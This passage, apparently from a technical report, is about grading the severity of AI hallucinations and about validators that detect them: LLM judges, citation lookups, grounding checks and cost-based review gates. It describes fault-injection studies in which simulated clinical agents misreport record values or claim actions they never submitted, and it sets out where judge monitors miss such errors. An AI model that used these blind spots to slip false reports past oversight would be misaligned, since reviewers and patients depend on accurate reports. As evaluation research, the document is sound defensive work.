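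An appendix uses a better test, which is to count severe errors directly. It reports 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different rates of errors scored 3 or more. This supports the basic claim, but the largest gap between models with similar error rates in the paper's table is about 3.5-fold, not tenfold. The judges may account for part of that gap, since their overcall rate ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the model.

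#### How much weight the study can bear

The count of 85 pairs is hard to verify. The paper attributes it to human scoring, but the human study it describes covered only 15 of the 21 models, with about 35 answers from each. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, compared with 210 for all 21. The paper also mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it cites for them contains only results from LLM judges. The values of *b* for DeepSeek and Ministral also match those in a table of judge scores. Judge scores alone give 31 pairs, which is the better-supported count.

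The study is a preprint by a single author, who set pass marks for its main tests in advance and reports that several failed. One failed test was whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predicted ranking of models correlated with the actual ranking at 0.44, below the required 0.75.

A bigger problem for severity scales is that the ranking of models by *b* changes with the number of steps. When the author reduced the scale from nine steps to seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five steps, 0.16. The ranking therefore depends on fine distinctions, but only six of the nine steps were reliably distinguishable in the pilot study. A team with three grades should compare the number of errors in each grade and ignore *b*.

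The paper also reports that 39% of the more severe errors were fabrications, compared with none of the mildest. This is partly circular, because the scale reserves its top two steps for fabrication and so partly grades the kind of error. For example, an invented book scores 4 even if nothing depends on it, while citing the wrong law in answer to a legal question scores 3.

Human and judge scores ranked the 15 models by *b* in a similar order (correlation 0.89). Judges may therefore be useful for comparing systems over many answers, even when their individual grades are too unreliable to justify blocking a document.

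### Agreement between judges

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) used LLM judges to grade six AI models' descriptions of chest X-rays on a scale from 1 (minor error) to 3 (clinically dangerous error). Two judges from different companies agreed on 97.4% of 2,158 outputs, with a kappa of 0.515. These figures imply chance agreement of about 95%, which would make sense if the judges were only deciding whether each output contained any hallucination, since nearly all outputs did. The kappa therefore seems to be weak evidence of how consistently the judges graded severity.

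The more relevant figure is the judges' 76.1% agreement on the top grade. It is not corrected for chance, and top grades were common. The main judge assigned at least one in 36% to 80% of outputs, depending on the model.

Wang and Li also report that the judge's severity grades were within one step of human grades in 97.1% of 175 samples. That is a weak test on a three-step scale, because only a 1 paired with a 3 fails it. A judge that gave every error a 2 would score 100%. The two authors, who have training in clinical informatics, assigned the human grades and settled disagreements by discussion.

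The instructions may also have raised the judge's grades, because they required a 3 for a "wrong treatment or missed finding", although the paper's own classification allows an omission to be a 1, 2 or 3. Kappa between the judge and the authors was only 0.15 on whether an output contained any hallucination. Wang and Li attribute this to the small number of clean outputs, which does lower kappa, but the judge also reported hallucinations in 34 of the 38 outputs that the authors had found clean.

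#### Asking the same model again

Barański and colleagues studied words that speech recognition systems had added to transcripts of company earnings calls. They asked GPT-4o mini to grade each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe, repeated the request five times and took the most common answer. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of grades, was above 0.79.

A model can give the same grade every time and still be wrong, and repeating the grading will not reveal the mistake. Suppose an analyst asks whether the company will cut its dividend, and the system inserts a "yeah" that nobody said. A model that treats "yeah" as harmless filler could grade the error as minor five times out of five, although an investor might sell shares because of it.

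The study also reports a kappa of 0.87 between human annotators on whether words were hallucinated. This figure does not measure whether people would agree with the model's severity grades.

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they cost little and can rule out a judge model that changes its grades between runs, which makes it unsuitable for a gate. Showing that a judge grades well requires comparing its grades with those of independent people who understand the reader and the decision.

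### What improves agreement

Using several graders has the clearest support. In *ERRORQUAKE*, averaging three people's ratings raised reliability from 0.66 to 0.85. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging three annotators' scores made translation scores more stable. But averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the graders share. If none of them knows that the company requires a year of reliable service, all three will grade the misleading claim about outages as less severe than it is.

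Skilled graders with enough time find more errors and may grade them differently. Popov and colleagues repeated part of a translation evaluation using annotators with verified English skills, who spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation. These annotators found 3.34 errors per passage, up from 0.65, and graded half of them as major, up from a third. The study cannot separate the effects of skill, time and the extra examples of major and minor errors that the new annotators had. The choice of graders can change the results greatly, but the study does not show that better graders agree more about severity.

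Clear rules for disputed cases probably help graders agree. Almaghout and colleagues found unusually high human agreement, with an alpha above 0.90, on translations from English that were supposed to be in Egyptian Arabic. About 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions told annotators to score these zero. The annotators followed the rule, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right. A rule for invented evidence might also reduce disagreement among clinicians, although *When Rubrics Fail* did not test one. The Arabic result is also a reason to test whether a judge follows each rule, using examples where that rule determines the grade.

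People also grade more consistently when they can compare texts. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), by Almaghout and colleagues, reports that annotators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations of the same text side by side than when they judged each translation separately. Anchor examples might similarly help people grade severity more consistently.

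Showing people a model's suggestions can raise agreement too. Almaghout and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which annotators who saw AI suggestions marked 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5 and agreed with each other more. Some of that agreement may come from annotators accepting the same suggestions, including wrong ones. A team that wants an independent check on a model judge should therefore collect human grades before showing anyone the judge's grades.

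A less risky use of models is to look for inconsistent graders. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, one model agreed much more with one set of human annotations than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest investigating such cases, since one group of annotators may be the problem. The model's agreement with one group does not prove that group was right.

Anchor examples are widely recommended, but the evidence for them is indirect. *ERRORQUAKE* provides three worked examples per step of its scale, and Popov and colleagues give examples for their five levels of severity. Neither compares graders who had the examples with graders who did not. An organisation could test this itself by having two pairs of graders rate the same 100 marked errors, giving both pairs the scale but only one pair the anchor examples, and comparing each pair's agreement (kappa) at the boundary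 between critical and major.

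## What validators detect and miss

A validator can catch an error only if the error shows up in whatever the validator compares. A program that looks up citations will never notice a wrong dose, and a language model that reads a report without its sources can't tell an accurate price from an invented one. Most validators belong to one of three families:

| Family | What it needs | What it returns | What it typically misses |
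|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | The work product, a fixed rule and often a trusted record | Pass or fail | Anything outside the rule, and false statements made of valid parts |
| Grounding check | The work product and a collection of sources | A verdict on each claim | Omissions, misleading combinations of true claims, and errors for which it finds the wrong passage |
| LLM judge | The work product, instructions and usually the sources | A verdict or score, often with an explanation | Omissions, and errors that only missing evidence would reveal |

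The last two families overlap because most grounding checks also use a language model. In a grounding check, the model compares one claim at a time with a few passages, while an LLM judge usually reads the whole work product at once.

### Deterministic checks

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, so it gives the same result whenever the text and the records are the same. A schema check, for instance, tests whether a document has the required parts in the required form. Suppose the company choosing between payroll suppliers A and B uses a report template with fields for the price, the contract length and the penalties. A schema check would catch the missing termination penalty, which many other validators would miss because they examine only the text that is present. But the schema check would pass the report if the AI system filled the field with an invented amount.

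A recalculation check repeats the arithmetic in a draft. It finds figures that disagree with each other but misses a wrong figure that the draft uses consistently. For example, if a draft lists A at £1.2m and B at £1.6m, it would fail the check if it gave the difference as £500,000. It would pass if it gave £400,000, even if B's real price was £2.1m.

A program would catch the wrong price if it identified what each number in the draft describes and compared it with the source's figure for the same thing. Simpler programs only test whether the number appears somewhere in the source, so they would pass £1.2m if B's offer also mentioned £1.2m of insurance cover. A strict program would wrongly flag the rounded figure "£2.1m" if the offer gave the price as £2,098,000.

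Other checks look up names in an outside record. For example, a program can test whether each software package that AI-written code imports exists in the public registry. This catches invented packages, unless somebody has since registered the name, which an attacker might do to spread malicious code.

#### Looking up citations

Invented citations are a good target for automated lookup because people often miss them. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers citing nonexistent works among those published at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. All had been through the conferences' selection process. Such citations can look convincing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models often attached real authors' names to fictitious titles.

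A citation checker extracts the references from a document, splits each into author, title, year and so on, and searches for a matching record in scholarly databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand. They had found 33 problematic references, including some that nobody could trace and others with wrong titles, authors or identifiers:

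| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to incomplete records, gaps in the databases and errors extracting references from PDFs. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, so the tools' ranking could change with other documents.

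A failed lookup is therefore a reason to search further. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, found no title match for 239 of 904 references that appeared to cite publications in that field. The researchers removed those with a credible publication record, and a second reviewer searched databases, publishers' pages and the web for the rest. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no such publication and the reference contained demonstrably invented details.

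Passing a lookup doesn't prove that a citation is sound either. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), when models cite real works, they usually get the title right but often get the volume, pages or digital identifier wrong. A tool that matches only titles would pass these citations. More seriously, the source may exist without supporting the claim. A program that checked only whether a judgment existed would have passed the lawyer's misattributed quotation in *Flycatcher*.

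### Grounding checks

A grounding check tests what the sources support. It usually has three steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into short claims, such as "B costs £1.2m".
2. A search program finds the passages in the sources that are closest in meaning to each claim.
3. A language model decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

Each step can introduce mistakes. Splitting the basketball report into claims separates "Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies" from "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", so the check can't catch the false impression that they were teammates. The search may return last year's price list, and the model may misread the right passage. The check also misses omissions, because it only looks up claims that appear in the text.

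#### The audit of cardiology answers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* measured how often such a check is right. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European guidelines from memory, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with the five closest passages. The researchers repeated this three times with each of four search methods, for 1,920 runs in all. They then audited all 606 flags from the first round of checking, and a practising internist reviewed every flag that they took for a true hallucination:

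| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The guideline agreed with the claim, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another medical source supported the claim | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The last group may be harmful. If the other version is out of date, the claim is still an error for a doctor who must follow the current one.

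Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs. The 284 true hallucinations came down to 59 distinct errors:

| Kind of error | Distinct errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a threshold or dose | 25 | 42% |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 | 24% |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 14% |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10% |
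| Content attributed to a part of the guideline that does not contain it | 6 | 10% |

A falsely attributed recommendation may still be good advice, so the study's ranking of false attribution as the most clinically dangerous kind of hallucination is doubtful as a general rule.

The check also missed many errors. Depending on the search method, a single run flagged an average of 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, and three runs with the same method together flagged 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two cents. These rates may be too low because each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, which may not have contained all the errors counted as missed. They may also be too high because the 59 errors exclude any that no run flagged.

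In a separate test of what the check missed, the internist judged 100 claims it had accepted, without knowing the models' verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, while the check correctly flagged 284. It therefore caught an estimated 39% of the wrong claims, though the true figure could be from 23% to 75%. All five errors were close to the correct information. Two answers, for example, gave a threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute, when the guideline gives 170.

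The system also rewrote the claims it flagged, up to three times. The study reports that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error in a claim that the check was rejecting at the end. This figure leaves out wrong claims that the check had accepted, about one for every four answers. Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors counted. When the check wrongly rejected a correct claim, the rewriting model sometimes replaced it with a false one.

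### LLM judges

To use an LLM judge, a team writes instructions that describe what counts as an error, then gives the judge the work product and usually the sources. The judge returns a verdict or score, which a program converts into a flag. Unlike a fixed rule, a judge can sometimes catch a problem that nobody anticipated. For example, it might flag that "no outages in 2025" covers one month at most, but it can't detect this without the date when B's service began.

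*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much this evidence matters. In a simulated hospital, AI agents (language models that take actions by calling other software) looked up patients' records and ordered tests, drugs and referrals. The judges had to decide whether each agent had done its task correctly and safely.

#### How the fault-injection study worked

Ghafouri used fault injection, planting known errors to see whether a check finds them. She started with 193 correct runs, 137 by agents and 56 she had scripted, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. There were eight types of error, from a tenfold change in a dose to a skipped laboratory check. She also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as a trailing zero after a decimal point, to test whether judges reacted to any change at all.

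Fixed rules based on the NCC MERP medication-error index assigned each fault one of four levels of potential harm:

- **S0:** no plausible effect on the patient
- **S1:** no harm, or a need for monitoring only
- **S2:** temporary harm that requires treatment
- **S3:** permanent harm, a need for life-sustaining treatment, or death

A dose ten times too high was S3, for instance, while one ten times too low was S2.

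Six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, judged the correct and faulty runs separately. Recall alone would have been misleading, because a judge that flags everything catches every fault. The study therefore used paired discrimination, written Δ, which compares each faulty run with its correct original:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the correct run flagged) ÷ all pairs

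Δ equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged. Suppose a judge flags only the faulty run in 40 of 60 pairs, only the correct run in 10, and both or neither in the rest. Then Δ is (40 − 10) ÷ 60, or 0.5. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags every run scores 0.

#### What the judges needed to see

The results depended heavily on the evidence that the judges received. The ranges below cover different sets of instructions, and the discrimination figures are for faults that did not change the agent's final answer:

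| Evidence | Δ | S3 faults missed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 11–21% | 54–56% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46–0.49 | 0% | 39–44% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.80–0.83 | 3–8% | 6–8% |

The first row shows why the paired measure matters. Judges that received only the final answer had a recall of 79% to 89% on the S3 faults, even though they had no way to detect them. All of these faults were of types that left the final answer unchanged, so the judges received the same text for the correct and faulty runs and flagged that sort of task whether or not anything was wrong.

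When the judges could also see the tool calls, which show what the agent requested and ordered, they no longer missed any S3 faults. But they still flagged about four in ten correct runs, probably because they could not see the laboratory results that justified an order. Adding the system's responses cut false alarms to 6–8%, but the judges then missed 3–8% of S3 faults. That range is small in absolute terms, since six judges assessing 12 such faults gave 72 verdicts, of which 3% is two and 8% is six.

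In some tests the judges also received the agent's own reasoning. This did not improve discrimination overall, and it lowered it by 0.18 for faults where the agent misreported a value from the record. Changing the instructions altered discrimination by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same.

#### What each method caught

Ghafouri compared the judges with two automated checks. The benchmark's own grader has reference answers, which would not exist in a real hospital. A separate rule-based checker has no reference answers but tests patient identity, doses, required laboratory checks and whether the agent's statements match the record. The table gives the percentage of faults that each method caught, with the judges receiving all the evidence:

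| Fault | Runs | Grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's record number | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Order placed or left out against the laboratory result | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
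| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All faults | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

When the planted fault was a skipped laboratory check, the grader accepted every run because the outcome was still right. Among 587 accepted runs without planted faults, the checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result that justified this.

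The checker and the judges worked well together because they missed different faults. The checker had no rule for wrong codes, but a majority of the judges caught every one. The judges sometimes missed false reports of completion, which the checker always caught. Either the checker or a majority of the judges flagged 97% of the faults. Combining all six judges helped less, raising discrimination from 0.81 for the best judge to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same faults.

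Despite the 97% overall figure, the checker and judges together caught only about four in five misreported values, the fault most like a hallucination in a written document. Misreported values are the only type in the table that both missed, so the dozen or so undetected faults must all be of that type. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts from the judges and found nine whose explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

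The study also can't show how many false alarms the combination would raise in practice. Every correct run had to pass the checker to enter the study, so the checker could not wrongly flag any of them. If faults were rare, most of the strongest judge's flags would be false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of its flags would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

The evidence on the most severe faults is thin. Of the 12 S3 faults, nine were wrong doses, two were ignored laboratory results and one was a wrong code. Fixed rules set the harm levels, and no clinician reviewed them. Ghafouri scripted 32 of the 34 correct runs that contained medication orders. The tasks were short, all in one simulated system, and each faulty run contained a single fault. The judges were open-weight models from 2025, so newer models might do better. Even MedGemma, a medical version of the general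 model Gemma 3, missed four of the nine wrong doses, while the other five judges caught them all when given the full evidence.

### Omissions

The judges caught nearly all of the skipped laboratory checks, which were a kind of omission. But those checks were required steps in a short record of actions. A missing fact in a clinical note is much harder for a judge to notice, because a consultation contains many facts and a good note leaves some out.

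*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and one with a single planted error. The researchers tried eight judge designs, which differed in whether they asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale, compared with 0 in Ghafouri's study.

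The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on information that the researchers had added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The results were no better when judges assessed single notes, as they must in practice, where they have no sound copy for comparison. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Most of the other designs flagged few notes, whether complete or not.

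A missing allergy is probably harder for the judge to detect than an invented symptom because the omission leaves no sentence to compare with the transcript. Asking "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell the judge where to look. Rewording the question, taking several votes and having a program optimise the instructions all failed to produce a usable check.

Listing the facts first worked better. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then looks for each one in the note. The judge therefore answers many specific questions, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?", instead of one vague one. This method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt telling the judge to follow the same procedure caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Both methods still missed most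 of the omissions, especially when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For instance, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but mentioned in the diagnosis.

The eight designs ran without the extended reasoning that newer models can do before answering, so their results may understate what a judge can achieve. The instructions that caught 36.9% helped little until the researchers let the model reason. A second family of models did somewhat better on single notes, but it was also much worse at catching omissions than additions or alterations. People may not share this weakness. In a study the researchers cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

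### Are severe errors easier to detect?

It would be convenient if the most harmful errors were also the easiest to catch. The six errors in the procurement report suggest that this need not be so:

| Error | Grade | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| B's price is £1.2m instead of £2.1m | Critical | Matching numbers to B's offer |
| The regulation does not exist | Major | Looking it up in a legal database |
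| The termination penalty is missing | Major | A required field, or a list of expected facts |
| "No outages in 2025" covers one month at most | Major | An LLM judge that has B's launch date |
| A real study does not support the claim | Minor | A grounding check that has the study's text |
| B's founding year is off by one | Minor | Matching numbers to a company register |

The same method easily catches the critical error in the price and the minor error in the founding year, but the misleading sentence about outages is harder to catch. Whether a check catches an error depends on the kind of error and whether the check has the right source.

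Some research does find that worse errors are easier to detect, but "worse" here means further from the truth. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that need no source. These calculate statistics from a model's internal activity as it processes a statement, on the theory that false statements produce different patterns. The researchers gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, correct statements such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and versions with the number changed by increasing amounts.

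They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector, which measures how strongly each word or part of a word attends to itself, gave these results:

| Subject | Smallest errors | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Years of historical events | 0.61 | 0.75 |
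| Counting words | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| All three together | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Larger errors were easier to detect in every subject, but the detector remained weak on counting and when the subjects were mixed. The scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the model layer that worked best in that case. When Yeats and colleagues compared each answer's pattern with those for nearby numbers, detection of the smallest errors across all subjects rose to between 0.89 and 0.96, which shows that small errors were not inherently hard to find.

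Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, appear to find something similar in summaries of financial reports. They sorted invented figures into three levels by how hard they expected them to be to detect, and compared a rule-based detector with two human annotators. The counts cover only cases where the annotators agreed:

| Level | Example | Hallucinations missed | False alarms |
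|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1%) | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (47%) | 2 of 53 (4%) |
| Implied quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 16 of 35 (46%) | 9 of 75 (12%) |

The detector rarely missed overt inventions but missed nearly half of the subtler, second-level ones. Much of this difference may come from a gap in the rules. Of the 34 misses, 32 involved source texts that contained no amounts, and the published results for the three main models contain no second-level flags for such texts. Without those texts, the miss rate would be about 5%.

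The levels also don't measure harm. An investor who reads that a company earned "3.3 billion" is misled as much as one who reads "USD 3.3 billion". A false statement that debt is stable could do more harm than either if a lender relied on it. A team that reports only the 1% miss rate might therefore overlook the errors that matter most to its readers.

Two of the studies grade errors by consequence or clinical importance, and in both, judges detected severe errors modestly better than others. In Ghafouri's study, discrimination was 0.16 higher for S3 faults than for the rest. But most S3 faults were tenfold dose errors, which judges catch well at any level of harm, so the type of fault may explain the difference. The 18 S2 and S3 faults that a majority of judges missed were all misreported values. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best of the eight designs scored 0.68 on critical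 omissions and 0.57 on peripheral ones. Even 0.68 is far from reliable, and the judge did little better than guessing on notes where the missing fact still appeared elsewhere.

A fairer test would compare errors that differ only in their consequences. The letter that gave a blood pressure of 138 instead of 142 contained a critical error because the clinic starts treatment at 140, but the same error would be minor in a clinic that starts at 150. A program that checks the letter against the record compares the same two numbers in both clinics, so it is equally likely to catch the error in either.

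## Deciding what a failed check should trigger

A validator reports that a check failed, but not how much the failure matters. In the procurement report, number matching catches both the wrong price and the wrong founding year and returns the same result for each. The table lists the severity grade of each of the six errors beside the result a gate would receive from a validator that could catch it.

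| Validator | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Number matching | Fail: B's cost is £1.2m in the draft and £2.1m in B's offer | Critical |
| Number matching | Fail: B's founding year is 2012 in the draft and 2011 in the company register | Minor |
| Legal database lookup | Fail: no record of the regulation | Major |
| Required fields | Fail: the termination penalty is empty | Major |
| LLM judge | Fail: "no outages in 2025" covers one month at most | Major |
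| Grounding check | Fail: the cited study does not support the claim | Minor |

A program could not work out the last column from the other two. The size of a mismatch would not help either, because the error in the blood pressure reading was small but critical.

### Where the severity comes from

A team can supply the missing grade by marking the critical parts of the document before the AI system writes it, having a model or a person grade each flag afterwards, or giving every failure of a particular check the same grade.

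Marking critical fields in advance suits documents with fixed fields. The procurement team would list the price and the mandatory requirements as critical, and the number-matching program could then report that a failed price check is in a critical field and a failed founding-year check is in an ordinary one. People make these choices once, before anyone is waiting for a report. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads financial documents, shows that if errors in different fields have different consequences, no single confidence threshold for sending fields to a person is generally best for all of them.

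Advance marking fails when a serious error appears somewhere nobody marked. For example, the sentence about outages might be in a paragraph on B's history, outside any field. It also fails when a field's importance depends on the case. The founding year, for instance, matters more if the company requires a minimum time in business.

There is a little evidence on how much such a list misses. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested AI agents for high-severity errors defined beforehand, such as naming the wrong side of the body. The scoring covered structured statements, so the researchers also searched the free text of 1,272 test runs in which they had found no high-severity error. They found none in the 137 suspicious sentences they reviewed, or in the 15 runs whose text they read in full. This is reassuring about the errors on the list, but 15 runs are too few to rule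 out serious errors of other kinds.

Grading flags afterwards can take the context into account. *HalluDetect* (2025), a system for checking legal chatbots, uses a language model to list possible hallucinations in one pass and score each from 1 to 5 for severity in another, discarding everything below 4. Flags scored 3 are discarded just like those scored 1, so nobody would learn of a major error that the model had graded too leniently. Because models' individual severity grades are unreliable, it is safer to sort the flags by score and keep the low-scoring ones where somebody can read a sample. A person who knows the decision at stake would grade better, but reviewing every flag by hand takes up much of the time the automated check was supposed to save.

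Giving each check a fixed grade takes the least work. It works for checks so narrow that nearly all the errors they catch have similar consequences, such as a program that flags any dose above the legal maximum. It fails for broad checks such as number matching. Sorting errors by kind does not solve this, because errors of one kind can span the whole severity scale. In the classification that Wang and Li used for chest X-rays, an invented finding can have any grade from 1 to 3, and an invented collapsed lung on a normal image gets a 3.

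Most teams will need to combine these methods. For procurement reports, they might mark the price and requirements in advance, treat every failed legal lookup as major, and have a buyer grade whatever the LLM judge flags. If two methods give different grades, the more severe grade should stand for now, as in any other dispute.

### Four actions

When a check fails, the gate can do one of four things:

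- Block the draft, which goes back for correction and cannot go out until it passes the check.
- Hold the draft for review by a person, who may correct it or release it unchanged.
- Annotate the draft and send it out with a visible note beside the doubtful passage.
- Pass the draft unchanged and keep a record of the flag.

The right response to a failed check depends on both the severity of the error and how often the check's flags are correct. Blocking critical errors, holding major ones and annotating minor ones accounts only for severity. In the audit of cardiology answers, fewer than half of the flagged claims were hallucinations, so a gate that blocked every flagged claim would have sent back more correct claims than false ones.

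Blocking suits checks that are almost never wrong and errors with an obvious correction, such as an empty required field. When a flag is serious but uncertain, it is better to hold the document for a person to review. Holding stops the document just as blocking does, so it is not a weaker response to a critical error.

Annotating the output lets the reader work around a possible error. With a note such as "B's offer gives a different price", the head of procurement knows what to check and where. A general notice on every page that AI content may contain errors gives her no reason to doubt one figure more than another. Even a specific note works only if she acts on it, so annotation is a poor safeguard against a critical error.

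### When a review is worth its cost

Holding every flagged document would be safe but expensive. Whether a particular review is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the probability *p* that the flagged passage is wrong, the loss *L* if the reader relies on the error, the chance *d* that the reviewer catches it, and the cost *c* of the review. On average, the two choices cost:

release without review = *p* × *L*

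hold for review = *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

The second line includes the errors that the reviewer misses. Holding is cheaper when the second line is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

hold when *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* ÷ (*L* × *d*)

Suppose a review costs £20 and the reviewer always catches the error. If the error would cost £10,000, the review is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. If the error would cost £5, the review isn't worthwhile even when the flag is certainly right, because the review costs more than the error.

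Real reviewers miss errors. If they caught only 30%, roughly the share doctors caught in AI-drafted messages to patients, the threshold for the £10,000 error would rise to 0.67%. More documents would then be released without review because review is less effective, even though the documents are no safer. For a serious error, that is a reason to improve the review or find a check reliable enough to justify blocking documents that fail it.

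*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for AI agents that either act or pass a task to a person, assuming that the person is always right. With the costs above, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 99.8% likely to be correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* makes a different assumption, that a reviewed field has a fixed chance *r* of being wrong, however likely it was to be right beforehand:

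hold when *p* > *r* + *c* ÷ *L*

This version allows for reviewers who introduce errors, for instance by mistyping a correct figure. If *r* is 1%, the threshold for the £10,000 error is 1.2%, six times the threshold with a perfect reviewer. A field that is 99.5% likely to be right is then better left unreviewed, even if the review is free.

#### Estimating the loss and the cost

Nobody knows the exact loss from an error in a report, but a rough figure is often enough to apply the rule. If half of a validator's flags are real and a review by a perfect reviewer costs £20, the review is worthwhile when the error would lose more than £40. A team could use one figure for each grade, such as £10,000 for critical, £500 for major and £5 for minor errors. A £20 review would then be worthwhile when the chance that a flag is real is above 0.2% for critical errors or 4% for major errors, and never for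 minor errors.

The cost of review is easier to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate, so 20 minutes at £60 an hour would cost £20. In urgent work, the estimate should also account for delay, because a discharge letter that waits overnight for a reviewer may keep a patient in hospital for another day.

Teams that don't want to put a price on an injury can set the threshold directly, but this still implies a price. If a review costs £20 and a team reviews anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error, it is valuing the harm at £200,000. A hospital that finds this figure too low should lower the threshold.

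#### Estimating the probability

The best estimate of *p* is usually the validator's measured precision on similar flags. If 47% of a grounding check's flags have been right, the next one has about a 47% chance of being right. A language model's stated confidence is less dependable. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a systematic bias in such estimates raises the average cost, and even a small bias matters when the stakes are high. A model that overstates its chance of being right by one percentage point would act alone at a true probability of 98.8% instead of 99.8%, so it could skip a £20 review when the expected loss was nearly £120.

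Mentioning the stakes to the model may make its estimates worse. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for probabilities under two policies, one with equal costs for both kinds of mistake and one with a cost of 10. With the same high-cost threshold applied to both sets, the probabilities given under the high-cost policy led to larger losses for all four reviewers. It is therefore better to ask a judge only how likely an error is and consider severity afterwards. Even with the better probabilities, the reviewers were not good enough to approve code alone. They accepted at most 2.25% of the candidates, and the reviewer that accepted none had the lowest loss.

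The probability must also apply to whatever the gate is deciding on. If a report has 200 claims, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. A gate that releases whole reports needs the 18% figure. When two validators report on the same passage, their results must also be combined into one probability. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares ways of doing this and gives an example in which the combined probability is 0.30. At that probability, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

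#### When there are too few reviewers

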